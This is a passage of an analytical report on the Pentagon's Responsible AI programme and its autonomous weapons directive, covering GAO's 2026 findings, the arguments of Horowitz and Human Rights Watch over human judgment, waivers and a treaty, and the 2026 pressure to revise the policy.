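GAO reported on 14 October 2026 that 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks were still incomplete as of April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed it (GAO-27-107837). The count is a rough measure, because a simple appointment counts as much as a new testing system.

The findings on staffing and coordination are more worrying. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and the working council that had prepared the Pathway did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other priorities had kept the division from organising meetings. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that these included guidance on generative AI and work on government-wide resources for managing AI risk.

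Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap in meetings, they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous site's summary of the GAO report. The Joint Staff, for example, had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway. The council resumed its meetings, but it had no charter, and GAO warned that it was "at risk of lapsing again".

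GAO also surveyed officials at ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets, NPR reported, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But four said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Air Force officials complained that companies' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms, according to Bot Mutiny, which makes it hard to meet the tenet of traceability. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so a survey of ten projects can't show how common these problems are.

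These results are weak evidence about Kahl's own performance, because Responsible AI was the CDAO's job and the council stopped meeting more than a year after he left. The department's priorities had also changed by January 2026, when it issued a new AI strategy that put more emphasis on speed. GAO says the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. That addition concerns the conditions suppliers place on their products, while the 2020 principles dealt with how the department itself should build and use AI.

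GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that the department address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. A GAO representative told NPR that the department agreed with both new recommendations but had not carried out either by 22 October, only eight days after the report was published. The staff shortage looks likely to persist, because GAO wrote that the department is "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing". Bot Mutiny's summary links this to the restructuring that followed the CDAO's move.

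## How was the weapons policy explained in public, and do the criticisms hold?

Horowitz made the detailed public case for Directive 3000.09. Kahl's written answers to the Senate before he took office mention AI once and don't mention autonomous weapons. Critics have a good case that the directive leaves the human role vague and that the Pentagon has disclosed too little about its reviews. Their complaint that the directive omits the word "control" is weaker, and their call for a treaty concerns US foreign policy more than anything a Pentagon directive could settle.

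### Kahl's own words

Kahl's one reference to AI appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Colin Kahl* (2021), his written answers for the hearing of 4 March 2021. The committee asked for his priorities and for subjects the department had neglected. He replied that the policy organisation had to be set up to meet "emerging mission requirements in areas such as artificial intelligence", quantum computing, climate change and energy. This was more specific than the remark about technology that Defense News picked out, and it fits his later decision to create the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. But he was discussing how to organise the work, and did not indicate what rules he wanted for weapons.

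Kahl had studied AI as an academic. Michèle Flournoy, who had held the post he was nominated for under President Obama, introduced him at his confirmation hearing. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Dr. Colin H. Kahl* (2021), she said he had been working on how AI and machine learning might affect deterrence and "strategic stability", roughly the absence of pressure on rival powers to strike first. The committee's chairman, Jack Reed, listed AI among the disruptive technologies that might require new policies and new offices. Kahl's opening statement covered the pandemic, China, nuclear weapons, climate change and cyberattacks. It did not mention AI, though it called for "spurring technological innovation".

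All of this came nearly two years before the directive, so it can't show what Kahl thought of the text his staff later wrote.

The clearest limit on military AI from Kahl's time in office concerns nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Horowitz quotes it, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using them. Kahl's charter included nuclear posture, but that doesn't show that he wrote the commitment. At CSIS, Horowitz said that earlier leaders had strongly implied such a policy without making it official. He also mentioned a 2022 joint statement by the United States, Britain and France on human control over nuclear use, and invited other nuclear powers to make the same promise.

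### The department's case

At CSIS on 9 January 2024, Horowitz called the 2023 revision "mostly a good governance move", meaning that it cleared up confusion inside and outside the Pentagon about what the policy allowed. He said it prohibits no weapon and only requires senior officials to give some an extra review. In 2025 he called the belief that the directive requires a human in the loop "perhaps the most pernicious" of the myths about it, because that belief discouraged the services from developing weapons they were free to propose.

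His main argument for trusting the department was its self-interest. "Nobody wants their weapon systems to work more than the Department of Defense," he told CSIS. On this view, safety and military effectiveness go together.

The argument is persuasive for failures that would endanger American troops or waste the weapon, but less so for harm to other people. A weapon could reliably destroy the vehicles it was built to destroy and still kill more civilians than a more cautious design would. The military also has legal and political reasons to care about civilian deaths, but these are separate from wanting the weapon to work, and a service rushing to field it may weigh them differently.

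Horowitz openly acknowledged the technology's weaknesses. He thought it much easier to show that an algorithm can recognise enemy ships or planes than to show that it can attack the right individual people. It would be hardest to show that a weapon could judge for itself whether someone was a combatant. His rule of thumb was that autonomy works better on a "cleaner" battlefield. He could imagine a future drone that flies alongside crewed fighters and, once a commander has authorised the mission, fires at enemy bombers as it identifies them. An autonomous tank would probably need far more human oversight because it could meet so many different situations and targets.

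These expectations are sensible, but they are Horowitz's own, and the directive doesn't set them as limits. A military service could still ask for approval of a weapon that hunts individual soldiers.

Kahl's descriptions of the senior review also differ. In 2024 he called getting several under secretaries and the vice chairman to approve a weapon twice "a huge bureaucratic lift". In 2025 he called the review a simple checklist that placed no undue burden on the services. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the criteria may be ordinary even if the signatures are hard to get. But he also blamed the slow adoption of autonomous weapons partly on fear of bureaucracy, and his 2024 description suggests that some of that fear was reasonable.

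### The political declaration

The United States made much the same case to other governments. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it had worked on with the Pentagon. Countries that endorse it commit to the laws of war, appropriate testing, and other measures that Horowitz described as good governance. He told CSIS that 51 countries, including the United States, had joined by January 2024. Russia and China had not joined.

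Horowitz later presented the declaration and the directive together as a model for countries writing their own policies. That aim seems realistic, because many governments have no detailed rules. The declaration offers much less protection against the militaries the Pentagon most expects to fight, although Horowitz hoped they would eventually sign.

### "Judgment" or "control"

Soon after the directive appeared, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in a joint critique that it could help the United States develop autonomous weapons when it should restrain them. Horowitz would probably agree that the policy could help develop such weapons, since he praises it for enabling them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the weapons are acceptable at all.

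The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the critics want "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. Horowitz replies that "meaningful human control" implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons don't meet, let alone unguided ones. For example, nobody can steer an ordinary artillery shell after it leaves the gun, yet few people would say a machine decided where it should land.

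Horowitz has the stronger argument if "control" means watching a weapon until it hits. But a gunner firing a shell has chosen a place to hit, while the commander who sends out Horowitz's drone has chosen a mission and a type of target, and leaves the drone to find the particular aircraft. The longer a weapon searches and the wider the area it covers, the less the original human decision determines who or what gets hit.

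The directive limits the time and area of an attack to what commanders intend, but it doesn't specify how much a commander has to know before letting a weapon select targets. Human Rights Watch is right that it also leaves unclear what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgment and who decides. Requiring "meaningful human control" instead wouldn't fix that, because "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate".

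The nuclear pledge shows that the department can accept a firm rule on human involvement when it thinks the stakes justify one. It resists a similar rule for other weapons because it believes the rule would put the military at a disadvantage, particularly in a war where jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator. Critics can reasonably answer that some non-nuclear uses, such as attacks on individual people, also deserve a firm rule.

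One smaller complaint, about wording, doesn't hold up. Human Rights Watch noticed that the new text replaces "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional and merely followed the department's style guide, which does tell drafters not to use "shall".

### The waiver

Human Rights Watch counts the Deputy Secretary's power to waive senior review among the directive's "significant loopholes" and wants the department to limit its use. The department's general defence of its system partly answers this criticism. Horowitz told CSIS that senior review comes on top of the testing and other requirements that apply to every weapon. By that reasoning, a waiver removes only the senior review and leaves the other requirements in place, including the separate legal review that the services must carry out.

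The senior review that a waiver removes is important, though, because it lets officials outside the service that wants the weapon refuse it. An "urgent military need" is most likely to arise during a war, when commanders are under the greatest pressure to accept a weapon that testers don't fully understand. Some kind of emergency procedure is defensible, but the directive puts no time limit on a waiver and doesn't define "urgent". Congress has since required the department to report waivers to it, which makes it harder to overuse them quietly but doesn't limit them.

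In its summary of the policy, the International Human Rights Clinic mistakenly describes the ordinary requirements for approval as conditions for "a waiver". This small error lends some support to Horowitz's complaint that people misread the directive.

### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

The public evidence is thin, and most of it comes from before the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch collected the main statements.

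| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Pentagon spokesperson | No weapon had been required to undergo senior review |
| 2019, in a paper updated in November 2022 | Congressional Research Service | No weapon was known to have gone through it |
| 30 January 2023 | Pentagon official, briefing campaigners | Would not comment on individual weapons |
| Early 2023 | International Human Rights Clinic | The requirement appeared never to have been used |

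The official did tell campaigners that the department was "constantly having conversations" about whether particular weapons needed review. In his later accounts, Horowitz doesn't name a weapon that had been through the process. The examples in his 2025 article are either exempt, like the Navy's Phalanx gun, or imaginary. None of these statements shows Kahl approving or refusing a weapon, so he may never have had occasion to use his veto.

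The record could be empty for several reasons. The Congressional Research Service gave the simplest: the United States was not known to be developing weapons of this kind. The services may also have avoided proposing them, as Horowitz's account of the myths would suggest. Or they may have classified their weapons as semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt. That would be the most worrying explanation, because the services would be deciding for themselves when the safeguard applied. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without more information from the department.

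The critics' complaint about secrecy is therefore their strongest. Security is a good reason to withhold a weapon's name or weaknesses, but a poor one to withhold the number of reviews completed, refused or waived each year. Kahl told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2021 that public transparency about counterterrorism operations and the use of force was "vitally important". He was discussing military operations, so he didn't break a promise when the department kept quiet about weapons reviews. But the same reasoning applies to those reviews, because the public can't judge a safeguard without knowing whether anyone uses it.

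### The missing ban

Human Rights Watch wants national laws and an international treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under rules that kept humans in control. The group counted more than 70 countries that saw a treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable. The United States had instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, which won little support.

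A moral disagreement underlies this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called machines that could target and attack people by themselves "morally repugnant". By contrast, when Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event, asked about Russia using autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Horowitz said the United States might well have concerns, but "probably not inherently because it was autonomous". His test was whether an army followed the laws of war.

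If Guterres is right, the directive has a basic flaw, because better testing can't make such weapons acceptable. But if Horowitz is right, a ban could rule out a weapon that hits the wrong people less often than a frightened soldier does. The legal review that the directive requires can identify a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but it can't settle whether a machine should choose a human target at all.

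A treaty would also face practical obstacles. The International Human Rights Clinic lists China, Russia, Israel, India and the United States among the countries that have resisted negotiating one, so an early treaty might bind few of the militaries investing most in the technology. Compliance would be hard to verify. Kahl told the Senate Armed Services Committee that any future nuclear arms control agreement with Russia should be verifiable, and inspectors can count missile silos. But an autonomous drone may differ from one that waits for an operator by a few lines of software. This difficulty is a reason to expect cheating, though a treaty could still create a stigma, as bans on other weapons have.

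The Pentagon could not have created a treaty by rewriting its own directive, nor could it have written rules for police forces and border agencies, another gap the critics identify. But it could have adopted a ban for its own forces on weapons that target people, and it chose not to, so that criticism applies directly to the policy Kahl's office wrote.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive lets the United States sell autonomous weapons abroad under existing procedures and so lose sole control of them. The directive gives the Under Secretary for Policy a say in these sales but sets no special standard for them. At his 2021 hearing, Kahl told the Senate Armed Services Committee that arms sales should match "our values" as well as national interests. An export rule for autonomous weapons would have been one way to apply that principle.

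### The pressure to revise it in 2026

By 2026 some of the pressure on the directive came from people worried about the speed and scale of the Pentagon's plans. At a hearing on 19 May, Senator Joni Ernst, who had opposed Kahl's nomination five years earlier, pointed to the budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the request would raise the group's funding from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. Ernst said the department was also combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

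Her complaint could support either tighter rules or a faster process, and the directive has weaknesses in both respects. Suppose software identifies 200 possible targets in an hour and an operator approves each one after looking at it for a few seconds. The operator has formally selected every target, so the weapons that strike them can count as semi-autonomous and skip senior review. The directive covers whether a person made the selection, but has much less on whether that person had time to think.

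The process could also delay updates. Repeating the senior review after each substantial change may be workable for a new missile every few years. It would be much harder for a large fleet of drones if engineers rewrote the software every month, and officials would then be more tempted to use the waiver.

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, also thinks the directive needs updating. His view matters because he has a vote in the senior review. The 2026 article in Just Security was more conservative about the directive's definitions, arguing that they don't need an overhaul. They work well for most weapons, and changing them could disrupt programmes that already rely on them. But they don't address the hurried operator, and they can be hard to apply, as in the article's own example of a drone swarm chasing a scattered tank formation.

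In 2025 Horowitz had recommended a more modest change: the department should explain the existing policy better, and officials should talk about human responsibility for the use of force instead of a "human in the loop". This might correct the myths, but it wouldn't give reviewers more time or operators a clearer standard. He acknowledged that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive, which was then still in force. A year later Ernst still used it as the benchmark for the new programmes.

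The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, drew attention again to the directive's lack of a ban on autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly raised concerns about the administration's move to cut off federal work with the company, according to Capitol Releases. Anthropic had objected to removing safeguards that stopped its models from being used for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Since the department's policy leaves every type of autonomous weapon open to approval, a firm prohibition has to come from somewhere else. A supplier's contract is an unreliable way to impose one because the government can look for another supplier.
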